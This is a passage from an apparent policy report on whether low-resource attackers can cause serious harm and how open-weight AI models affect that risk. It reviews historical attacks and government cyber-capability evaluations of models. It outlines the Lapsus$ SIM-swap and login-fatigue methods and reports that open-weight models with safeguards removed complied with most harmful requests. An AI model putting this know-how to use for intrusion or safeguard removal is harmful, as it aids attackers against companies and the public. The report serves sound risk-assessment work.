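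The harm spread further after one of the three students who made Mirai published its source code at the end of September 2016. Other people built variants, which competed for the same devices. The students did not plead guilty to the October disruption, and someone who was under 18 at the time later admitted to an attack that contributed to it. Because the students had already done the programming, somebody with even less skill could disrupt the internet for a region. Nobody has a reliable total for the damage, which consisted of many outages, mostly short, for a large number of victims.

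### Teenagers inside well-defended companies

Lapsus$, a group of hackers, broke into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported in *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) that the group had 8 to 10 known members, based mainly in Britain and Brazil, and that some were juveniles. According to Lanterman (2023), a court found that one member, an 18-year-old from Oxford, had leaked clips of an unreleased game while on bail. The companies had large security budgets and presumably expected them to keep out anyone less capable than a state or a major crime syndicate.

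Many of them relied on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a code sent by text message. To get round it, Lapsus$ members collected personal details about an employee, sometimes by sending phone and internet companies fake emergency requests in the name of the police. They then hijacked the account of a worker at the employee's phone company and used the company's customer tools to move the employee's number to their own SIM card. When they asked to reset the employee's password, they received the code.

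Other hackers whom the Board studied sent repeated login prompts, sometimes late at night, until a tired employee approved one. Once inside, they looked for passwords that staff had left in spreadsheets, chat messages and scripts. They also exploited flaws that already had a fix. Researchers told the Board that they had seen no "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. In *Cyber Safety Review Board's examination of the Lapsus$ attacks*, Joyce (2023), a Board member, calls the techniques "surprisingly low-cost".

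Lapsus$ did have some money, however. It advertised up to $20,000 a week for phone company employees who would perform SIM swaps. At that rate, one insider would cost over $1 million a year, the whole budget of an OC3 operation, though the group may not have paid what it advertised. Some of the hackers in the inquiry bought stolen logins from specialist brokers with cryptocurrency taken from earlier victims. The group had no state support or custom-built tools, and some of its members were minors.

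The Board warns that its examples of harm mix press reports, attackers' claims and victims' disclosures. They include the theft of source code from several technology companies and the deletion of a national database of COVID-19 vaccination records after an attack on Brazil's health ministry. One company lost two certificates used to prove that software is genuine, and other criminals later signed malware with them. Some hackers in this circle reported false emergencies to send armed police to the homes of security staff. The FBI found no evidence that anyone had paid Lapsus$ a ransom, although an expert told the Board that some victims had. Rockstar Games, the maker of the unreleased game, told the British court that recovery had cost it $5 million. These harms are serious, but no single known incident comes near $1 billion in losses or 50 casualties.

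The inquiry also recorded failed attacks. Lapsus$ tried to take over the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff, but extra protections on those accounts stopped it. Companies whose staff proved their identity with an app or a physical token, rather than a text message, resisted attacks better. In at least one case, the attackers announced a break-in while they were still copying data, and the victim cut off their access. The breached companies had judged their security by its strongest parts, but attackers could get in through a helpdesk worker or a phone shop.

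The Board did not try to prove which group carried out which attack, because members moved between groups and used similar methods. Its evidence is better on how this type of attacker works than on what Lapsus$ alone did.

### The cost of the September 11 attacks

On 11 September 2001, nineteen men hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the official 9/11 Commission's final report, calls the resources behind the attack "trivial" on a governmental scale. In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration had listed a suicide hijacking among the possible plots by al Qaeda, the group behind the attacks, but judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners had also imagined a hijacked airliner being used as a weapon, but they expected it to come from overseas, which would leave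 time to send up fighters.

Both groups of officials were wrong about what the hijackers wanted and where the aircraft would take off. Neither had reasoned that such an attack would cost too much. The Commission thought that an analysis from the enemy's side would soon have shown that the real constraint was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Al Qaeda had never had such a person before. It solved this problem by sending committed recruits to American flight schools, which was one of the plot's main expenses. The attackers didn't have to buy the aircraft, the most expensive equipment in the attack, because they hijacked them from airlines.

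The 9/11 plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, and about $300,000 of that passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts. A man in Dubai sent the hijackers $119,500 in six transfers, the largest $70,000, and said he kept most of the cash in a laundry bag at home. The hijackers brought in more as cash and traveller's cheques. Banks were looking for drug money and large frauds, and these payments resembled neither. Shortly before the attacks the hijackers sent about $26,000 back, so a lack of money was evidently not limiting them by then.

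The 9/11 attacks are weaker evidence that poorly resourced actors can cause serious harm than their cost suggests, because a well-funded organisation was behind them. According to Roth, Greenburg and Wille's *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a 9/11 Commission staff study, al Qaeda took in about $30 million a year and paid some $20 million of it to the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan and sheltered it. The plot used less than 2% of one year's income. That cost estimate excludes the camps where al Qaeda selected and trained the hijackers, because the camps would have existed anyway. Nineteen people with $500,000 but without the camps, the sanctuary and the pool of recruits might not have managed the attacks.

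The London bombings of July 2005 are a better counterexample. Four men killed 52 people with home-made explosives, and the attack cost about $15,000, according to the Washington Institute's *Follow the Money* (2008), an opinion article on terrorist finance. That is close to OC2's budget. At least two of the men had been to Pakistan and had probably received some training there, but the attack needed no large organisation on the day.

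### The anthrax letters and the lone insider

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) counts at least 22 people infected, five of whom died. About 10,000 more people took antibiotics as a precaution. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one of the two worst-affected sorting centres stayed closed until March 2005. Decontaminating the buildings on Capitol Hill cost $27 million. The attack fell short of California's threshold of more than 50 casualties, and whether the damage exceeded $1 billion depends on how much of the disruption is counted.

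Health officials first assumed that spores would stay inside a sealed envelope, so they did not immediately treat postal workers. Two men at the Washington sorting centre died. Investigators did not know for years whether they were looking for a state, a terrorist organisation or an individual. The powder in the Washington letters was exceptionally pure, which suggested an expert, but it contained none of the additives that state weapons programmes use to help spores spread through the air.

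By 2007 the FBI had traced the spores to a flask called RMR-1029 at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher there for over twenty years, had created and maintained the batch. The Justice Department concluded that he had mailed the letters alone. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing and, in the department's view, could not explain why. He was also one of very few people in the country who knew how to make such pure spores. If the department is right, he needed hardly any money and no staff, because the army had supplied the strain, the equipment and two decades of practice.

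No court tested that conclusion, since Ivins killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request. It found that the evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The FBI had not fully explored other explanations for the genetic similarities, such as the same mutations arising independently. Someone would also have had to grow new spores from the flask's contents before mailing them. The committee did not see classified material and took no position on Ivins's guilt, which was outside its remit.

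The rest of the case is circumstantial and includes Ivins's late nights, his emails, the sale of matching envelopes near his home and his attempts to blame colleagues. Circumstantial evidence had already misled the FBI, which spent years investigating another scientist before clearing him. Still, the case for some kind of insider doesn't depend entirely on Ivins. The letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from nature only once, in Texas in 1981, so the attacker probably got it from a laboratory. The National Academies committee left a small doubt about that, because some tests on samples from an overseas site had given inconsistent signs of Ames, and it asked for a further review.

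The anthrax letters are good evidence that one person can carry out a biological attack. They provide very little evidence about whether a novice could, because the person whom the Justice Department blamed was among the most experienced anthrax handlers in the United States. An insider like this has little money but has the other resources that matter.

### Cheap drones with and without a state

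Bombing troops from the air once required an air force, but in 2016 and 2017 Islamic State, the jihadist group that then controlled parts of Iraq and Syria, dropped grenades on Iraqi troops from small drones that photographers buy for one or two thousand dollars. In October 2016 one of its drones exploded after Kurdish fighters had brought it down, killing two of the fighters and wounding two French soldiers. Control of the sky at the height where fighter jets fly did not protect troops from drones flying just above the rooftops. General Raymond Thomas, the head of US special operations forces, said in 2017 that such drones had been their most daunting problem of the previous year.

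Each of these attacks killed or injured few people, and the harm accumulated over many attacks. Islamic State was also not a low-resource attacker in every sense, since it taxed a large population and ran its own weapons workshops.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones, some of them at bases thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. It had smuggled the drones into Russia in lorries and launched them close to the bases. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had used 117 drones and taken more than eighteen months to prepare. The security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion of damage. American officials told Reuters that about 20 aircraft had been hit and about 10 destroyed.

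Russia had relied on distance to protect its bombers, but lorries brought the drones close to them. At an assumed $2,000 each, the 117 drones would have cost $234,000, roughly half the price of the 9/11 plot. The drones were the cheapest part of the operation, which also needed intelligence on the bases, a smuggling route, a secret workshop in Russia, trained pilots, a way to control the drones remotely, and a year and a half of salaries. That fits RAND's OC4, a year-long operation with state support, far better than it fits an individual with ordinary means.

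The Ukrainian operation was an act of war against military targets, so it is evidence about costs rather than misuse. A private group could buy the same drones, but it would lack most of what made the operation work. It would need less to attack a target less protected than a guarded air base.

### Why the defenders' estimates failed

| Case | Main reason the estimate failed | What else helped | Type of event | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion in one incident? |
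|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES machine, 1998 | Equipment became cheap | Specialist partners | Demonstration | No harm |
| RSA records, 2026 | Tools could be reused | AI agents; idle processors | Demonstration | No harm |
| Mirai, 2016 | Many targets shared one weakness | Published source code | Attacks with accumulated harm | Not shown |
| Lapsus$, 2021–22 | Targets were easier than believed | Bought logins; bribes offered to insiders | Attacks with accumulated harm | Not shown |
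| 9/11, 2001 | Target was easier than believed | Flight schools; a rich parent organisation | One-off attack | Yes |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | An insider supplied the skill | Leaking envelopes | One-off attack | Not by casualties; damage disputed |
| Islamic State drones, 2016–17 | Equipment became cheap | Workshops and territory | Attacks with accumulated harm | Not shown |
| Ukraine's drones, 2025 | Equipment became cheap | State staff and intelligence | One-off military operation | Yes, by Ukraine's figures |

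Most cases have more than one cause, so the column of main reasons involves some judgement. Mirai would fit equally well under reusable tools, since much of the later damage came from its published code.

Only some of the causes get worse with time. Equipment that is cheap today will probably be cheaper in five years, and published code stays available. But hijackers lost much of their advantage once passengers and crews knew that a hijacker might intend to crash the aircraft. An old threat model can therefore understate or overstate the danger. Estimates of attackers' resources should include a date, particularly when they depend on hardware prices.

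An open-weight model most resembles the reusable tools on this list. Anyone who downloads it benefits from the developer's work, much as later attackers benefited from the Mirai code. A model might also supply some of an insider's knowledge, but it cannot supply the flask of anthrax or the login to a phone company's customer system that insiders contributed in these cases.

In the table, the cases where attackers with few resources clearly killed more than 50 people involved aircraft or explosives. None of the digital attacks demonstrably caused $1 billion in damage in a single incident, even though the attackers got into some of the world's best-defended companies. The nearest candidate outside the table may be the ILOVEYOU computer worm of 2000, written by a former computing student in Manila. Press estimates put its damage in the billions of dollars, but these were rough guesses based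 largely on lost working time. These cases show that cyberattackers with few resources can cause the lower tier of harm, where losses add up over many victims, but they don't settle whether such attackers can cause the upper tier.

### The attacks missing from the list

These cases are famous because the attackers succeeded, so they cannot show how often weak attackers succeed. Five successes might come from ten attempts or from five thousand, a success rate of one in two or one in a thousand. Estimating the rate requires counting the failures as well, including those of groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that had plenty of money and still failed with biological weapons.

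Failed attacks are hard to count. A company that blocks a break-in rarely announces it, and a would-be bomber who gives up may leave no record. The Lapsus$ inquiry looked for failures, but it approached only organisations that had already disclosed an attack, and some of them refused to take part. Its finding that well-prepared companies resisted better is plausible, but it didn't report how many attacks were attempted, so a success rate can't be calculated.

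Hindsight adds a further bias. The 9/11 Commission cautioned that the path to an attack looks obvious afterwards, when everyone knows which warnings mattered. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, in a stream of tens of thousands of threat reports or more. The analysts who called such a hijacking unlikely may have been right about most of the plots they reviewed.

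Even a few successful attacks by people with few resources disprove the claim that only well-resourced actors can cause serious harm. The London bombers caused such harm with about $15,000. But a list of successful attacks doesn't contain the numbers planners would need to decide whether to spend more on stopping people like them than on stopping states.

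## When has a lack of money or skill held attackers back?

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, spent about five years and tens of millions of dollars trying to kill many people with biological and chemical weapons. Its biological weapons apparently harmed nobody, and its nerve gas killed 21 people in two attacks, far fewer than its leader wanted. Most failed attackers leave little for researchers to study, but in *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the sect's work with the help of former members, some of them on death row.

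### A rich sect with poor weapons

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga school that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in 1984. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, and one of its leaders put its wealth at about $1.5 billion. Asahara's inner circle included graduates in physics, chemistry, medicine and virology. He preached that the world was about to end, and after he and his followers all lost in the 1990 parliamentary election, he set out to bring about the end himself.

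Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had trained in veterinary medicine and then studied viruses. Both his weapons came from bacteria, which were not his speciality. In 1990 he collected soil in the hope of growing the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, a nerve poison. He could have ordered it from a scientific supplier, but the sect presumably feared that the police would trace the order. Members grew hundreds of tonnes of liquid in home-made tanks and sprayed it from trucks in 20 to 40 releases in and around Tokyo. Their targets included the parliament, the imperial palace and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, including a member who had slipped into a tank and nearly drowned.

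In 1993 Endo tried to make an anthrax weapon from a strain that vets use to vaccinate cattle. His colleagues told Danzig's team that he believed he could make the strain lethal by genetic engineering, but later analysis of a sample showed that he had failed. The sect also built its own sprayer because Asahara would not wait two months for a commercial one, and the sprayer broke down repeatedly.

The chemical programme went better. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, worked from published literature and made a few grams of the nerve agent sarin within about a month. Hideo Murai, the sect's head of science, then ordered the production of 70 tonnes. The sect built a factory whose staff eventually reached 100. The building and its contents cost an estimated $30 million, three times RAND's maximum budget for a standard operation by a leading state institution (OC4). The factory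 never produced any sarin. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, who worked on both programmes, blamed managers who had tried to copy a laboratory procedure at factory scale and did not know how to run such a project.

The sect made all its sarin in its own laboratories. In December 1993 members tried to gas the leader of a rival religion from a truck. An engineer had warned Murai that the truck's heating system would catch fire, but Murai had overruled him. The system caught fire, and one of the attackers needed an antidote to survive. In June 1994 the sect targeted judges who were hearing a land dispute in Matsumoto. The judges survived, but the gas drifted into nearby homes, killing eight people and injuring 200.

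On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on subway trains in Tokyo. The police were planning to raid the sect two days later. Members had destroyed most of their stock in January, after the press reported traces of sarin compounds near the sect's site, so they had to make a new batch in a hurry. It was about half as strong as the sarin used in Matsumoto. Thirteen people died. The usual figure of more than 6,000 injured broadly covers everyone who sought compensation. *Chronology of Aum Shinrikyo's CBW Activities* (Ballard, Pate et al., 2005) lists 17 people critically injured, 37 severely and 984 slightly. Even on that count, the attack exceeds the upper tier's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

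The sect had the money to buy land, equipment and front companies that could order chemicals, but it lacked people who could do the biology or manage the factory. Asahara made this worse by giving most of the work to his inner circle to keep the weapons secret, which cut the programme off from the skills of everyone else. Rank also counted for more than competence. Endo stood above Tsuchiya, the better scientist, and the sect once attacked the same man with both botulinum and sarin, apparently so that Endo could claim some of the credit.

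Aum was rich, so its sarin attacks can't show that a poor group could do the same. But its expensive factory contributed nothing to the deaths, because a trained chemist and a few helpers worked in small laboratories to make the sarin used in the attacks. A skilled group with much less money might have got as far if it could also buy the chemicals unnoticed and work undisturbed for two years. Despite the sect's failures, Nakagawa thought it would have managed mass production within a few more years, and Danzig and colleagues conclude that failed attempts by a persistent group should worry investigators more than they reassure them.

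### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Endo and Tsuchiya both had access to scientific literature, but it helped Tsuchiya far more, partly because he was more talented. Danzig and colleagues think the larger reason is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. At the launch of the study, Danzig said that biological work takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A chemist can also find out within an hour or so whether a product is any good. Endo never reliably knew what he had made, so he had little chance of learning from his mistakes.

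Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, has made the fullest case that tacit knowledge is the main barrier to biological weapons. Her best example comes from the Soviet Union, which had money, staff and state protection. Scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and detailed protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not make it work. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* reports that production took five years. The designers had to come and work beside the factory's staff, and then everyone needed three more years to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions, which produced a weapon that differed from the original.

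She writes that some of this knowledge belongs to one person, who may not even be aware of it, and some exists only in a team and disappears when the team splits up. More of it lies in an organisation's habits, such as whether junior staff can tell a manager that a truck will catch fire. Hiring one expert or stealing one protocol therefore brings in only part of what a programme needs. In an earlier paper, *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that secrecy makes it harder to bring this knowledge together, because people who must hide their work cannot share it freely, a description that fits Aum well.

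Her argument applies to novices who get help from an AI model. A model's instructions are explicit knowledge, however detailed they are, and she points out that somebody without training cannot tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one. Others reply that much tacit knowledge is a collection of small tips that nobody has bothered to write down, and that a model could provide them by answering questions at the bench. Laboratory trials with novices have begun to test which view is right.

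The Soviet evidence may overstate the barrier for terrorists, because the factory at Stepnogorsk was trying to produce a military weapon in quantity and a terrorist might settle for far less. Tacit knowledge also matters less in some fields than in others. Strangers could build on the Mirai botnet's code within weeks because a computer program runs the same way for whoever copies it, whereas Stepnogorsk's staff had the equivalent of the source code and were stuck for years. A threat model that assumes a high skill barrier may therefore be sound for pathogens but wrong for cyberattacks.

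Better advice might not have prevented Aum's failures either. Its members were sometimes told that a plan would fail and went ahead anyway. A model might have caught some of Endo's errors, but only if he had asked it and Asahara had been willing to listen to the answer.

### How rarely such attacks happen

Writing after the first edition of the Danzig study appeared in 2011, Bleek knew of only two attempts by non-state attackers to make a biological weapon and spread it through the air: Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001. Al Qaeda put considerable resources into chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to show a serious ability to use such weapons, according to Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*. They attribute the rarity of these attacks largely to the difficulty of making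 and deploying the weapons.

Incident databases support the same conclusion. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database covers some 200,000 attacks since 1970. Up to 2019, it lists 33 with biological agents, which killed nine people and injured 806. Of the injured, 751 fell ill in a single attack in 1984, when followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella, and none of them died.

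The database mostly omits failed attacks that nobody noticed. It lists only one biological attack in Japan, although Aum alone made dozens of releases. Including the missing failures would make biological attackers look even less successful. But a small total can also mean that few people tried. One of the two programmes on Bleek's list killed five people, which is not a low success rate, though two cases are too few to support a forecast. AI may change little if the count is low mainly because hardly anyone wants to attack this way, but it could matter a great deal if people want to and give up because it is too hard. The databases can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't record people who give up early.

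### Why terrorists choose simple tools

Glazzard and his co-authors favour a mixture of the two explanations. They argue that terrorists do innovate, but mostly by finding new uses for readily available things. The Provisional IRA, for example, set off bombs with a Swiss pocket timer made to remind motorists that their parking was about to run out. Terrorists were turning to knives and vehicles while presidents and prime ministers were warning that they might use weapons of mass destruction or devastating computer viruses. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

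Glazzard and colleagues draw on two lists of what makes a technology attractive to terrorists. One of them, by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, includes being accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to conceal and easy to adapt. Advanced weapons lack most of these traits. Glazzard and colleagues expect generative AI to speed up propaganda and research on targets, but they see little evidence that it gives terrorists abilities they lacked. They also worry that planning for imagined catastrophes takes officials' time away from likelier attacks. They admit that nobody has tested either list empirically.

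Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, replied later in 2026 that he agreed with nearly all of this reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed is cheap, simple and adaptable, and it is private because no company can log the questions or cut off access. Hadley argues that if terrorists prefer mundane tools, that is a reason to worry more about such models. His organisation tested two of them, and they complied with 89% and 100% of its harmful requests.

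Hadley concedes that removing safeguards can damage a model, and that the largest open-weight models need more hardware than an individual has at home. He thinks the hardware obstacle is temporary, because someone could run a model with its safeguards removed as a service and sell access to it.

Hadley is probably right about adoption. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also predicts that terrorist groups will rely on commercial and open-source AI rather than build their own, though it expects the effect to be cumulative, not revolutionary. But the lists are better for predicting which tools terrorists will adopt than how much harm those tools will add. Someone could use a model stripped of its safeguards every day and still drive a van into a crowd, perhaps on a better-chosen street. A model that doesn't refuse requests also does nothing about the barriers that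 stopped Endo, unless it can substitute for hands-on laboratory practice. Hadley's point is strongest for the many steps of a plot that involve only reading, writing and planning.

### Why most easy targets are left alone

Criminals who want money are often limited by the return on their time. Millions of people have weak passwords and out-of-date software, yet most of them come to no harm in any given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) sets out to explain why. An attacker who targets a large population has to make a profit on average across everyone tried, including people with good defences or nothing worth stealing. Security advice usually overlooks this because it considers one user at a time and treats anyone with a single weakness as almost certain to be robbed.

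Their example is a person whose password is the name of the family dog. An attacker who guessed the name could open the account, but attackers don't know in advance who uses a dog's name as a password. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the few accounts it opened were worth, so the dog's owner is safe despite the weak password.

An attack pays when the success rate multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost per target:

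*p* × *V* > *c*

Suppose a fraud works on 2% of the people a criminal tries and brings in $500 each time it works. The average attempt brings in 2% × $500 = $10. If researching and writing to each person takes two hours of work worth $40, the average attempt loses $30, and a sensible criminal does something else. If software does the same work for $0.50, the average attempt gains $9.50, even though the victims are no more careless and the criminal is no more skilled.

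Cheaper attacks also reach people who used to be safe because defrauding them cost more than it was likely to return. By the same condition, an attack breaks even when its success rate equals its cost divided by the payoff. That rate is 8% at $40 an attempt and 0.1% at $0.50. If a group is so careful that only one in 200 would fall for the fraud, targeting it was not worth a criminal's time at the old price but is well worth it at the new one.

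According to *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026), two criminals paid a programmer in 2016 to write a script that tried leaked passwords on GitHub, where companies store their code. More than 100,000 of the logins worked. The pair ranked the companies by the popularity of their websites, found Uber at the top and broke in. Sanabria says they used only one other set of logins before their arrest, leaving more than 99.99% of the working logins unused.

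Sanabria, a security analyst, concludes that there were too many easy targets and too few attackers. Another possible explanation, based on the economic model, is that many of the remaining logins led to code that was not worth the hours it would take to search. The two explanations are hard to separate because checking the passwords was automatic and took little effort, while using each one took a person's time. Either way, attackers were short of labour. If an AI agent can search a company's code for something valuable, that shortage eases, and more of the 100,000 become worth trying.

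Sanabria reports early prices for such labour, from criminals who used Cairn, an open-source tool that lets an AI model pursue a goal the user types in. The criminals knew so little that they left their control panels open to researchers, and about nine in ten of their attacks failed. But the attacks cost only $4.17 per target, or roughly $50 per successful break-in, so they would have turned a profit if the average break-in brought in more than $50. Only careless criminals get caught this way, and more competent ones may well pay less.

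The condition does not cover what happens after the break-in. A fraudster who can reach ten times as many victims still needs bank accounts to receive the money. The condition also describes only people seeking a profit. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner or kill strangers will accept a loss, although such people also have limited time and patience.

Under the model, cheaper attempts lead to more victims. This increases the lower tier of harm, the kind that adds up over many people, even if attackers gain no new abilities. Lower costs alone do not make the worst single attack more harmful. For example, cutting the cost of a scam email from $40 to $0.50 does not change the loss from each successful scam.

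More attempts can raise the chance that a rare, very harmful one succeeds only if each has some independent chance of working. Aum released botulinum liquid many times in 1990, but every batch probably had the same defects, so repeating the releases did not make success more likely.

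## How capable are the AI models that a low-resource attacker can get?

An AI agent supplies cheap labour only if the attacker can get a model good enough for the work. The attacker has three main options: a small model on a home computer, a large open-weight model on someone else's hardware, or a closed model used through an ordinary or stolen account. The most capable open-weight models are far too large for a home computer, so their test results are poor evidence of what small models can do.

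### What each option costs and who can see it

Small models are free to download and run on a gaming computer, where nobody else sees what the user asks.

Running one of the leading open-weight models takes much more hardware. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Kimi K3, released a month later by Moonshot AI, also Chinese, has 2.8 trillion, according to TechInformed. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 fills 744 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so the model needs at least six of them. Renting eight at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $24 an hour, or $576 a day. The rental company would have the customer's name and payment details, which could be false, but would not normally read the questions or the answers.

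Most attackers would find it cheaper to send requests to a company that already runs the model and charges by the token. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, two of Anthropic's closed models, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less. RAND's budget for an amateur attacker (OC1) is $1,000, which would pay for 11 such attempts with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or about 840 with V4-Pro.

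Someone who uses a closed model through a stolen account pays nothing and hides behind the owner's name, but the developer's filters still apply.

| Option | Cost | Who can see the use |
|---|---|---|
| Small model at home | A gaming computer and electricity | Nobody else |
| Large open-weight model on rented machines | About $24 an hour, at assumed prices | The cloud company sees the customer, but rarely the requests |
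| Large open-weight model through a hosting company | $1.19 to $46 for a long simulated attack | The host, if it checks |
| Closed model through an account | About $85 for the same simulated attack | The developer, which can also refuse or ban |

### What the British and American governments found

AISI mainly wanted to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It gave the models 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, taking programs apart to see how they work, attacking websites and breaking ciphers. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience. Another 25 call for one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

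GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the best models four months earlier. V4-Pro performed roughly as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11, as far as Opus 4.5 got, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

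AISI estimates from these results that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI trusts the 7-month figure less than the 4-month one because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

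The open-weight models were cheaper on the narrow tasks too. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These are probably among the easier tasks, so harder ones would cost more.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used different tests and reached much the same result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6 but still well behind the best closed models of the day. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model a flawed version of the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, together with the fix for the flaw. The model then has to write code that uses the flaw to carry out the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

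Some security firms had found a much smaller gap. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities in tests by Graphistry and Semgrep. Both findings can be true because spotting a flaw is usually easier than building an exploit for it.

Kimi K3 was stronger, reaching step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones" in the joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) and completing all the steps in one run out of ten. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average.

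One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network has no defenders, and the test doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert someone who blocks the attacker's access, and the other 19 attempts would then fail too. The two agencies conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access.

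Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In tests by the security company Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded from an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which could also hinder an attacker.

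### Why estimates of the lag differ

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones that was longer than AISI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on an index of cyber ability and found that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

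| Source | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for V4-Pro |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Several cyber benchmarks combined | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |

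Barry and AISI tested different models. AISI used its own tasks to look for the closed model that best matched each open-weight one, while Barry used a single scale. They may also have counted between different dates. AISI counts from one model's release to another's. Barry's title refers to how far behind open-weight models *are*, and if the count runs to October, it includes the roughly two months that GLM-5.3 had already been out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows how much the choice of dates can matter. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public closed models in general ability by 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and by 93 days on 3 December.

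AISI warned that GLM-5.2's short lag behind closed models does not show whether later open-weight models will catch up as quickly. GLM-5.2 matched closed models that came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. AISI describes those two models as among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen.

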